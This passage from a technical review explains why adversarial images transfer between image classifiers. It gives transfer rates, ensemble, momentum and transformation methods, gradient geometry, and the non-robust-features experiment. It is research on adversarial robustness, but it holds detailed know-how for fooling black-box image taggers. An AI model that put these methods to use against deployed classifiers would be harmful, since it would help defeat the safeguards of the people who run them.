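The high transfer rates came with heavy distortion. Liu and colleagues' single-source images had a root-mean-square distortion of about 23. An L∞ budget of 16 levels allows at most 16, because the root-mean-square change can't exceed the largest change to a single value. When Liu and colleagues kept the distortion below 2, the images still fooled the source network every time but rarely fooled another. A single-step attack on VGG-16 could make all 100 photos fool ResNet-152, but some needed a distortion of up to 81, almost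 a third of the brightness scale.

Adversarial images did not always transfer better between similar networks. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 17% of the images made for VGG-16, compared with 18% and 21% of those made for the two other ResNets. With only 100 photos, these differences amount to a few images. Swapping the source and target networks made a larger difference. GoogLeNet correctly labelled only 5% of the images made for VGG-16, while VGG-16 correctly labelled 19% of those made for GoogLeNet.

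All these figures concern a network's first choice of label, but a tagger usually returns several. Liu and colleagues also counted how often the correct label stayed among a network's top five. It stayed there for 15% to 71% of single-source untargeted images, so in many cases the attack had pushed the correct label down the list without removing it.

Targeted attacks were much harder to transfer than untargeted ones, which succeed with any of the 999 wrong labels. At a distortion of about 23, the source network gave the chosen label to every image, but the other networks almost never did. Liu and colleagues had deliberately chosen labels with meanings far from the originals, such as "sea lion" for a photo of a pug.

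Their solution was to attack several source models together, as an ensemble. Let pᵢ(x′) be the probability that source model i gives the chosen label for the image x′. The attack looks for the image that minimises

−ln(α₁p₁(x′) + α₂p₂(x′) + α₃p₃(x′) + α₄p₄(x′))

where the weights αᵢ add up to one. Liu and colleagues set them all to a quarter, so the attack raises the average probability of the chosen label. They reasoned that an image that fools several models is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

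The average can be high even if one model gives the chosen label a low probability. If three models give it a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.725. This is why even the source models gave the chosen label to only 63% to 99% of the images. The held-out fifth network gave the chosen label to 38% to 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The rate may have been higher for the ResNets because, when a ResNet was held out, two of the four source models were also ResNets.

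The extra source models made the targeted ensemble images more successful. These images had a distortion of about 30, compared with 23 for most single-source images, but single-source images with a distortion of 31 still got the chosen label at most 5% of the time. In untargeted attacks, the ensemble images worked better than single-source images despite having less distortion. Liu and colleagues also compared the networks' decision boundaries and tested the images on Clarifai, a commercial tagger.

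### Why some studies found little transfer

Rozsa, Günther and Boult reported far lower rates in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016). They took 10,000 ImageNet photos that eight networks all labelled correctly. With the fast gradient sign method, images made for VGG-16 fooled VGG-19, a slightly deeper network of the same design, 29.0% of the time. Between two separately trained versions of GoogLeNet, the rates were 14.2% and 12.9%. Images made for ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-50 in 12.1% of cases, and the reverse rate was 8.0%. With two other methods, which change influential pixels more than the rest, no rate reached 10%.

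Rozsa and colleagues' work differs from that of Liu and colleagues mainly in the size of the perturbations. They increased each perturbation only until the source network's label changed, which leaves the image just beyond the source's decision boundary. If the victim's boundary is a little further away, the victim still gives the right label. For one photo of a tiger shark, the largest change to any pixel value was 1 level on VGG-16 and 9 levels on ResNet-152, the most accurate of the eight networks.

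In the study by Rozsa and colleagues, images made for the ResNets, which required the largest perturbations, generally transferred best, while images made for AlexNet almost never transferred. The researchers suggest that stronger perturbations explain this. They also suggest why images made with the fast gradient sign method transferred better than those made with the other two methods. The method changes unimportant pixels as much as important ones, and the extra changes, which don't help fool the source network, may help fool others.

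Lindqvist found similarly low rates with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the source model. Images made for VGG19 fooled Inception v3 6% of the time and ResNet50 11% of the time. Images made for ResNet50 fooled Inception v3 9% of the time and VGG19 17% of the time. The largest change to any value in an image averaged only about 2 levels. When Lindqvist used PGD on the same two source models and allowed changes of up to 8 levels, the rates were 31% to 42%.

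Rozsa and colleagues argue that an image with a clearly visible change should not count as adversarial, which would exclude much of the evidence for high transfer. Their results are good evidence that the smallest perturbations are largely specific to one model. But someone attacking a tagger has no reason to stop at the smallest change that fools the source model, and will normally make the largest change viewers are likely to tolerate. Tests with a fixed limit on the size of the change are therefore more informative about such attacks.

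### Methods that raise the rate

An attack with a large budget can still transfer badly if it fits the source model too closely. Wang and colleagues showed this by running many attacks on ResNet-50 under one protocol, with a budget of 16 levels and usually ten steps. They used 1,000 photos from a set assembled for a 2017 competition. Researchers still use the same set and definition of success, as in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026).

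The table gives the percentage of images that each network mislabelled. ResNet-50 is the source, the network the images were made to fool. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, and ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which have a different design.

| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
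| Same method in ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Momentum, with blocks shuffled and rotated | 99.0 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 84.7 |
| Search for a flat region (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| Many random changes combined (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

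Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the source model but lowers it on every other network. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting, which usually means that a model has learned the details of its training data too closely. Here, the perturbation comes to depend on details of the source model that other models do not share. The remaining rows show different ways to prevent this.

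Momentum makes the attack less sensitive to the gradient of any single step. The attack keeps a running total g of the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

It then moves each pixel value according to the sign of gₜ₊₁. Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, puts the gradients of all steps on the same scale, and μ determines how much the earlier ones count. Suppose μ is 1 and the contributions for one pixel value over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2, in arbitrary units. The running total is 3, 5, 4 and 6, which stays positive, so the attack raises the pixel value at every step. Without momentum, it would have lowered the pixel value at the third step.

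Another approach uses gradients from several points near the current image. One such method, variance tuning, corrects each gradient with the average gradient at nearby points. It raised the rate on VGG-16 to 70.8% and on ViT to 31.9%. MEF searches for an image in a flat region, where the source's loss stays high even at the worst nearby point. Another model's loss will not peak in exactly the same place, so a broad region of high loss on the source is more likely than a narrow peak to overlap with one on the victim.

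Random resizing applies a similar idea to the image itself. At each step, the attack randomly resizes a copy of the image, pads it to a fixed size, and computes the gradient on that copy. This favours patterns that still work after small changes over those that depend on the exact position of the pixels. The finished adversarial image keeps its original size and layout.

Later methods vary the copies more. Some shift the image, scale its brightness or blend in a little of a picture from another class. The method in the fifth row of the table cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. Wang and colleagues found that changing parts of an image worked better than changing the whole, and that averaging the gradients of many copies helped further. OPS, the strongest method in the table, combines many such transformations with random perturbations.

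An attack can also target the middle of the network instead of its output. Each model's final layers compute label scores in their own way, but according to Wang and colleagues, the middle layers capture more of the features that different models share. The intermediate-level attack, one of the earliest methods of this type, changes an existing adversarial image so that the values in a chosen middle layer move further from those of the original photo.

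Some values in a model's middle layer affect the label more than others. The feature importance-aware attack finds them by hiding random parts of the photo, measuring how strongly each value affects the result, and averaging over many masked copies. It then suppresses the values that matter most. The results of such methods vary widely in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The best method is designed to separate features peculiar to the source model from features that other models are likely to use.

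Using more source models also raises the success rate, as it did for Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together and tested the images on transformers. The success rate was 32.2% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin, more than twice the rates of the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that, with larger ensembles, the loss the attack tries to minimise fell exponentially as the number of source models grew. With only a few source models, the success rate depended heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

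These techniques can work together, but comparisons between them are often unfair. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods did worse than variance tuning, an earlier method, when all were tested under the same conditions. Some papers had compared a method that transforms the image only against methods that don't, although transforming the image usually produces a higher transfer rate. Many recent attacks also compute gradients for many copies of an image at every step, so part of their advantage comes from extra computing time.

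### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and builds its answer from local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how to relate them to one another. Most early work on transfer used only convolutional networks, but a tagger today may use either design.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the momentum attack on ResNet-50 fooled three other convolutional networks 37% to 58% of the time, but four transformers only 15% to 28%. The gap shrinks with stronger attacks. OPS fooled all three convolutional networks more than 98% of the time and the transformers 91% to 97%. So a difference in design no longer gives undefended classifiers much protection against the best untargeted attack at 16 levels.

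Transfer in the other direction seems to be easier. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that all the attacks it compared did much worse from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, than in reverse. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they ran one attack designed for transformers on ViT, it fooled the four convolutional networks 61% to 80% of the time. However, they did not run that attack on a convolutional source, so their results do not show how much of its success was due to the direction.

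Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested a wider range of designs. Their source models were small versions of four designs, three convolutional and one transformer, and their victims were eight larger networks from several families. The budget was again 16 levels. On 2,000 ImageNet photos, the victims' average accuracy fell to 32.9%, so they mislabelled about two thirds of the images. When the source models had undergone adversarial training, the victims' accuracy fell further, to 26.6%. Awad and colleagues drew the photos at random from ImageNet's validation set, so these figures probably include some errors the victims would have made without an attack.

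Their attack, called MIG, adds momentum to a gradient averaged along a path from a black picture to the photo. Wang and colleagues also tested it, with the same budget. Images made for ResNet-50 fooled the seven other networks between 25% and 69% of the time, or 48% on average, compared with the 67% that Awad and colleagues found. Two studies of the same attack can therefore differ by almost 20 percentage points because they chose different models, photos and settings. The version of a model may matter too. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of a popular software library have retrained its ResNets on more varied images, and that the new versions resist attacks better.

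For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps on ResNet-50 and kept the budget at 16 levels. The most successful method, L2T, selects a new combination of image transformations at each step. It got the chosen label on 79% to 89% of the images on the three other convolutional networks. On the transformers, the rate ranged from 41.5% on ViT to 93.6% on Visformer. Liu and colleagues had reached at most 5% with a single source model and much more distortion, so most of this improvement must come from better methods, not larger changes to the image.

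Many other targeted attacks still transfer poorly. One that raises the source's score for the chosen label succeeded on 2% to 25% of the images, depending on the victim. Another, which also optimises over random crops of the photo, reached 100% on ResNet-50 itself but no more than 14% on any other network. Wang and colleagues also tested the ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, which had earlier succeeded on older designs with a larger budget. It got the chosen label on fewer than 1% of the images on each of the four transformers.

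An attacker also cannot tell from a high average whether one particular photo will work. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found it almost impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial image would fool a model the attacker had never seen. This uncertainty matters a great deal when a failed attempt would have serious consequences. It matters little if the attacker can upload hundreds of pictures and keep the ones that work.

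## Do models share the directions in which they fail?

A perturbation computed on one network can also fool a network with a different design, even though the two have no parameters in common. In geometric explanations of transfer, a perturbation is a step through the space of images, with a direction and a length. An image transfers if its step crosses the decision boundaries of both models. This is likely if the boundaries lie close together, or if the directions that raise one model's loss also raise the other's.

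### The shared linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues extended their linear explanation to transfer. In a linear model, any direction with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a long enough step in that direction changes the label. Adversarial images therefore fill broad regions, and an image in one model's region has a fair chance of being in another's too.

Two models that mislabel the same image often give it the same wrong label, which broad adversarial regions do not explain. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks trained with current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different parts of the data, since it would otherwise fail on new examples. Networks trained on different halves of a data set would then share those weights and the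 perturbations that exploit them.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether a deep network behaves like a linear classifier. They made adversarial images of digits using the deep network and showed them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a much less linear RBF network. If the deep network behaves linearly, the softmax classifier should repeat its mistakes more often than the RBF network does. Of the digits that the deep network mislabelled, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label to 54.6% and the RBF network to 16.0%. Much of this gap arose because the shallow models had different error rates. When the researchers counted only the digits that both the deep network and the shallow model got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the deep network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

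The difference supports the hypothesis, but the 54.3% agreement also needs explaining, because classifiers choosing at random among nine wrong labels would agree only 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues think the RBF network is partly linear, since it matched the softmax classifier's labels 53.6% of the time. Another possible reason is that some digits, such as 4 and 9, look alike, so even very different classifiers would confuse them. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer.

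Networks trained on ImageNet agree less. Liu and colleagues used VGG-16 to make single-step adversarial images and compared the wrong labels that five networks gave them. When two networks were both wrong, they chose the same label in 24% to 43% of cases if both were ResNets and in 13% to 23% of cases otherwise. Labels picked at random from the 999 wrong ones would match about 0.1% of the time, so the networks' mistakes are clearly related, although the wrong labels differed in most cases.

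### Gradients at nearly right angles

If models share their weights, their gradients should point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Liu and colleagues averaged this cosine over 100 ImageNet photos. The average was 0.03 to 0.04 between two ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and any other network, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and a ResNet. They concluded that the gradients were almost at right angles, and that the alignment Goodfellow and colleagues had described did not hold for ImageNet models.

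How much these small cosines matter depends on how they affect the victim's loss. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple rule for this. Let gₛ be the source model's gradient at the original photo x, and gᵥ the victim's. With an L2 budget of ε, the step that raises the source's loss fastest is

δ = ε · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖

If the victim's loss Jᵥ is roughly linear near the photo, then

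Jᵥ(x + δ) ≈ Jᵥ(x) + δ · gᵥ

Substituting the first formula into the second gives the rise in the victim's loss:

rise ≈ ε · (gₛ · gᵥ) / ‖gₛ‖ = ε · ‖gᵥ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the source is the victim, so the cosine is 1 and the rise is ε‖gᵥ‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that is left after transfer. For an L∞ budget the formula is slightly different, because the attack uses only the signs of the source's gradient.

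At a cosine of 0.05, an illustrative value a little above those that Liu and colleagues measured, the attack loses 95% of its effect. But a random direction is far less effective. In a space of n dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√n in magnitude, and is as likely to be negative as positive. For a photo with 150,528 values, that magnitude is about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 is 19 times as large, and the measured cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 are about 4 to 16 times as large.

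Suppose a victim gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.844, as in the three-label example at the start, so its loss is 0.17. Suppose also that its gradient has a size of 2 and that the attacker changes every pixel value by about 8 levels, which makes ε about 12 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. A random perturbation of this size would typically change the loss by only 0.06, and the photo would keep its label. With a cosine of 0.05, the loss rises from 0.17 to 1.37. The probability of "dog" falls to 0.25, so either "cat" or "car" must now have a higher probability. With a cosine of 0.02, the attacker would need a perturbation 2.5 times as large for the same effect.

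The rule therefore fits two results from the transfer tests. Images usually need much more distortion to fool a second network than to fool the source, and random noise of the same strength is much less effective than adversarial distortion. The rule is only a first approximation, because a deep network's loss does not stay linear over distortions this large.

### How far apart the boundaries are

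Liu and colleagues also mapped the boundaries by changing a photo of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. On the resulting plane of images, they outlined the region that each of the five networks labelled correctly. The five outlines lay close together. All five networks failed after a smaller change along VGG-16's gradient than in the random direction, despite the small cosines.

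A small hole inside VGG-16's correct region suggests why small perturbations transfer badly. VGG-16 mislabelled the image in that hole, but the other networks had no such hole, so an attack that stops there fools only VGG-16. Far from the original photo, the networks' labels differed, even among the ResNets. However, this is only one slice for one photo, and another slice could look different.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distances between the boundaries of three models over a whole test set of handwritten digits. The models were logistic regression (a linear classifier), a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network. From each digit, the researchers moved in a straight line until a model's label changed, and recorded the distance. They used three directions: towards an adversarial version of the digit, towards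 the nearest test digit of another class, and towards a random image with a different label. The gap between two models is the difference between their distances along the same line.

For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the source's boundary. This held in all three directions, so the boundaries are close in general, not only in the adversarial direction. Between two neural networks, the average L2 distance to the source's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the victim's boundary was on average 0.32 away from it. An attack that continues to about 2 will usually cross both. Tramèr and colleagues used perturbations of size 5. Adversarial training of the victim widened the gap to 0.63, which is still far too small to stop a perturbation of that size.

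The SVM was the exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to their SVM program, which trained a separate classifier for each digit and so posed a different problem for the attack.

### Counting the directions that work

Nearby boundaries leave open how many different perturbations two models share. Tramèr and colleagues counted the directions, all at right angles to each other, in which a digit could be changed to fool a model. Suppose that the victim's loss must rise by γ before the label changes, and that a step of size ε along the gradient g raises it by ε‖g‖. A step in another direction raises it enough if its cosine with the gradient is at least

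α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The squares of the cosines between g and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k of these directions each have a cosine of at least α, then kα² is at most 1, so k is at most 1/α². Tramèr and colleagues proved that the maximum k is exactly 1/α², rounded down, if the space has enough dimensions. If the step along the gradient is five times as strong as it needs to be, α is 0.2 and the maximum is 25 directions.

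They built these directions for each test digit on a small, fully connected network (the source) and tried them on a deeper one (the victim). On average, 44.28 directions fooled the source, and 24.87 of those also fooled the victim. The claim that the shared space has about 25 dimensions, out of the 784 in a 28-by-28-pixel digit, is based on that second average. Random mixtures of the source's directions also fooled the source 99% of the time and the victim 89%, so the two models share a continuous region of adversarial images.

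The figure of 25 depends heavily on the models and on the size of the perturbation. With two convolutional networks, the averages fell to 15.18 directions on the source and 2.24 on the victim, although random mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time. The perturbations were also strong, with an L2 norm of 5. This is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the smallest distortions that had fooled digit networks in 2013.

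The same arithmetic helps reconcile nearly orthogonal gradients with frequent transfer. Up to 400 perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.05 with a single victim's gradient. Many source models could therefore each have some effect on that victim, even if their gradients were perpendicular to one another. No study discussed here has counted such directions for ImageNet networks, so this shows only that the two findings are compatible.

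### Why a simpler source can work better

The size of the victim's gradient and the cosine are the two quantities in the first-order rule that depend on the victim. Demontis and colleagues tested both, along with a third factor that concerns the source, on telling 8s from 9s. They trained linear classifiers, SVMs and small neural networks, each with weak and with strong regularisation. They trained the source and victim on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and repeated everything ten times with different splits of the data.

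Strong regularisation gave a model smaller gradients and made it harder to fool in white-box attacks, as the rule predicts. But gradient size predicted vulnerability fairly well only between versions of the same kind of model. One of the logistic classifiers had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. The cosine between two models' gradients was a good predictor of transfer. When the gradients were better aligned, black-box attacks tended to come closer to the white-box error rate.

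The third factor is how much the source's loss changes when it is trained on a different sample of the same data. A weakly regularised model has a rugged loss, and an attack on it may stop at a small peak that exists only because of the particular training examples. Strong regularisation smooths out such peaks. In the tests on digits, sources whose loss varied more between training sets transferred worse. The simpler version of each model was on average the better source, even when the sources were trained on only a fifth of their data. But the simpler models took larger perturbations to fool, which made the changes to the images more visible.

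In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They proved that, for certain two-layer ReLU networks, a direction that fools all of them also fools linear classifiers trained on the same data, but the reverse need not hold. They took this to suggest that perturbations made on more complex models transfer better. The results conflict partly because the two papers define the comparison differently. Demontis and colleagues varied the regularisation within one type of model, while Charles and colleagues compared two types and put no limit on the length of the step. Neither result justifies a general rule that the simplest available source model is best.

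Work on deeper networks mostly supports the preference for smooth sources. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* gives a theoretical bound linking transfer to how flat the source's loss is around the adversarial image. This is consistent with the success of attacks that search for flat regions. The bound also includes the largest difference between the source's and the victim's losses near that image. An attacker can flatten the source's loss but can't control how much the victim's loss differs from it.

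Awad and colleagues found that attacks transfer better from adversarially trained source models, and smoothness may not be the only reason. They traced which parts of a photo determined each model's label and found that the adversarially trained models relied more on meaningful parts of the object. An attack on these models would then disturb features that many other models also use. Ordinary source models can have the same advantage when the victim model has a closely related design.

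### Away from the original photo

The first-order rule uses the gradients at the original photo, but attacks such as PGD compute a new gradient at every step. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested which gradients matter, using 500 ImageNet photos and eight pairs of source and victim models. It studied random resizing, which usually improves transfer from ordinary networks but can harm it when the source network was trained to resist attacks. For each photo, the researchers recorded how well the signs of the two models' gradients agreed and whether resizing changed the attack's outcome.

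In all eight pairs, the outcome was modestly connected with average agreement over the ten steps of the attack, but had no detectable connection with agreement at the original photo. The pattern was clearer across whole sets of photos. Whenever resizing changed the average agreement, the victim's loss and the success rate changed in the same direction. This supports the idea behind the first-order rule, but also shows that a single measurement at the starting point, like that of Liu and colleagues, can miss what happens later in the attack.

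The boundaries may also match better near the photo than further away. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) used as its source a "student", a network trained to imitate other networks. The student's images transferred especially well after a single step but less well with PGD, which follows a longer path. In plots, the student's boundary resembled the victim's within about 6 units of the original image but not across the wider view of 50 units, which may explain the difference. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that models' boundaries partly agree near the thin sheet of natural images and diverge away from it, so that an attack that drifts off the sheet comes to depend on peculiarities of its source. The paper bases its attack on this assumption but does not measure it directly.

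Some recent attacks try to separate the useful part of the source model's gradient from the rest. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the gradient as a mixture of a component that works across models and one specific to the source. Drawing on earlier work, the paper places the source-specific component mainly in the high frequencies, patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. An attack that keeps only the signs of the gradient adds this component to the image again at every step. If this account is right, two models' gradients could have a small overall cosine but match much better in the coarser patterns.

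### What the theorems guarantee

Under some conditions, one can prove that models share adversarial directions. Charles and colleagues did so for linear classifiers that separate two classes of training examples without error. Give each example xᵢ a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. Of all the linear classifiers that make no mistakes, one leaves the widest gap between the classes. By a standard result, its weights are

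w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

Now take any other classifier without mistakes, with weights w and an offset b. It gives every example a score on the correct side, so yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is at least some positive number γ. Then

w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0

The offset makes no difference because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Since the dot product is positive, a step against w* lowers the score of every positive example on every such classifier. A long enough step makes all these scores negative.

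This confirms part of what Goodfellow and colleagues had supposed, because learning the same examples does force linear models to share a weakness. Charles and colleagues extended the result, with high probability and for most of the training examples, to linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. But w* is a specially constructed direction. They show with a two-dimensional example that the most natural direction for attacking one linear classifier may leave another's labels unchanged. The step needed may also be large enough to notice.

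Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a result that covers classifiers of every kind but makes strong assumptions about the images. It requires that

- a generator g produces each image from a list z of d random numbers, drawn independently from a standard bell curve;
- the generator is smooth, so that small changes to z make only small changes to the image;
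- the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the generated images; and
- no label covers more than a fraction ½ − δ of the images, according to one of the classifiers.

In the simplest case, moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. The theorem then states that the probability of there being a perturbation of size η or less that changes both classifiers' labels is at least

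1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2) − 2δ

For η = 2L and δ = 0.05, this is 0.73. If d is 100, L is 1, and the images are scaled to have the same average norm as the lists z, a typical image has a norm of about 10. A perturbation of norm 2 is then a fifth of the image's norm.

The proof relies on a property of bell curves in many dimensions. If a region contains half of the probability, nearly all the remaining points lie within a distance of 2 or 3 of it. The points whose images neither classifier labels "dog" hold at least half of the probability, so a point z whose image both classifiers label "dog" almost certainly has one of them nearby. Moving from z to that point changes both labels but does not change the image much, because the generator is smooth.

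The theorem guarantees that a shared perturbation exists, but not that an attack on one model will find it. The perturbation it guarantees is also far larger than attacks need in practice. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the companion theorem for single classifiers predicts that a quarter of the images can be mislabelled after a change of 10% of their norm. Fawzi and colleagues found that changes of about 0.02% were enough to do this to two ordinary networks. The theorem gives a reason why accurate models should share some large perturbations, but it does not explain most of the vulnerability of real networks.

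*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives a more recent proof for a targeted attack that matches local features of the altered photo with those of a target picture. The proof shows that choosing the matches carefully moves the victim model closer to the target than treating them all alike, after one small enough step. But it assumes that the source model's gradients for good and bad matches affect the victim differently, and a full explanation of transfer would have to account for this relation between the two models.

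### Why are the boundaries close at all?

Angles and distances describe how two models are alike, but not why. Similar internal workings are one possible cause, but models can apparently share weaknesses to altered pixels without them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks that change a model's input with attacks that change the numbers inside the model. It finds that attacks on the input generally transfer, while for attacks on the internal numbers, it matters whether the two models arrange their internal representations similarly.

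The data may also explain why models share these directions. Tramèr and colleagues made perturbations for 3s and 7s without using any model. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, took the difference, and shifted every digit towards the other class by an L2 distance of 4. Some of the results showed a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still read them easily. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. A quadratic classifier, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, fell from 99.3% to 51%. For this task, Tramèr and colleagues proved that every accurate linear or quadratic classifier is vulnerable to the shift, so any two of them share adversarial images.

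They then changed the data so that transfer stopped. Before the change, adversarial images transferred between the linear and the quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. The researchers added an artificial mark to the two central pixels of every digit, allowing pixels to have negative values. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel reveals the class by itself, so the linear classifier ignored the mark and still used the digit's shape. The quadratic classifier could identify the class perfectly by multiplying the two values.

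Both classifiers remained easy to fool. The usual perturbation fooled the linear classifier, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither change transferred to the other classifier, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both. Two accurate but fragile models therefore need not share adversarial images, even when they learn from the same pictures. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural data set contains patterns that would make models differ in this way.

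## Do models learn the same fragile patterns from their data?

As the marked 3s and 7s showed, two accurate classifiers need not share adversarial images if they rely on different patterns. Classifiers of real photos often do share them, which suggests that they rely on the same patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that people cannot see many of these patterns. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses anything in the pixels that helps predict the label. A faint texture is as useful as a pair of ears if both predict "cat" equally well. A small perturbation that reverses the texture may then fool every classifier that has learned to use it.

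### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a problem with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1.

- A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, where E stands for the average over the data.
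- A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget: E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the condition for usefulness but not the one for robustness.

A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the sum. Suppose it must tell cats from dogs using two features with a weight of 1 each. The shape of the ears agrees with the label by 0.8 on average, and a permitted perturbation can lower this by at most 0.1. A texture in the fur agrees by 0.5, but a perturbation can lower this by 1.5. Before an attack, the average score in favour of the right animal is 1.3. Afterwards the ears contribute 0.7 and the texture −1.0, so the score is −0.3 and the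 typical answer is wrong. A classifier that used only the ears would still typically answer correctly after the attack, but it would lose the useful information that the texture provides in ordinary photos.

If a feature measures an image's position along a single direction, and the photos have a standard deviation of σ along that direction, the scaled feature changes by 1/σ for each unit of movement. An L2 budget of ε can therefore lower y · f(x) by up to ε/σ, so the feature is robust only if ρ is larger than ε/σ. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 5, the reduction is 0.1. With the same ε and σ = 0.25, it is 2, so the feature cannot be robust, because ρ cannot exceed 1.

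Fragile features thus lie along directions in which photos hardly vary. According to Tanay and Griffin, a decision boundary can tilt along these same directions. They attributed the tilt to overfitting, whereas Ilyas and colleagues think these directions carry real information about the label. For two classes that follow bell curves, Ilyas and colleagues proved that, at a given total variance, an attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

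### Training on images with the wrong labels

The main evidence comes from an experiment on whether perturbations contain useful features. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on the training photos.
2. For each training photo, choose a class t that will serve as the target.
3. Perturb the photo with PGD until the classifier labels it t. The L2 budget is 0.5, an average change of about 2.3 levels per pixel value.
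4. Store the perturbed photo with t as its label.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these relabelled photos only.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary photos with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target in two ways. In one version they picked it at random, so the visible object had almost nothing to do with the label. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every photo of a deer was labeled "dog" and every photo of a bird was labeled "cat". In this second version the visible object did predict the label during training, but a classifier that learned to rely on it would wrongly call deer "dog" in the test.

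| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photos, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photos, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results have no such simple baseline, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories grouped into the nine classes are in the "dog" class.

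To a person, the training photos in the second and third rows look like ordinary photos with mistaken labels. Someone who learned the labels only from these photos would fail the test, and in the third row would learn the wrong name for almost every object. If the perturbations were accidental quirks of the ResNet-50, a new classifier might learn to recognise them, but that would not help it label ordinary photos, which do not contain them. The new classifiers succeeded because the perturbations towards "dog" contained something that ordinary photos of dogs also contain.

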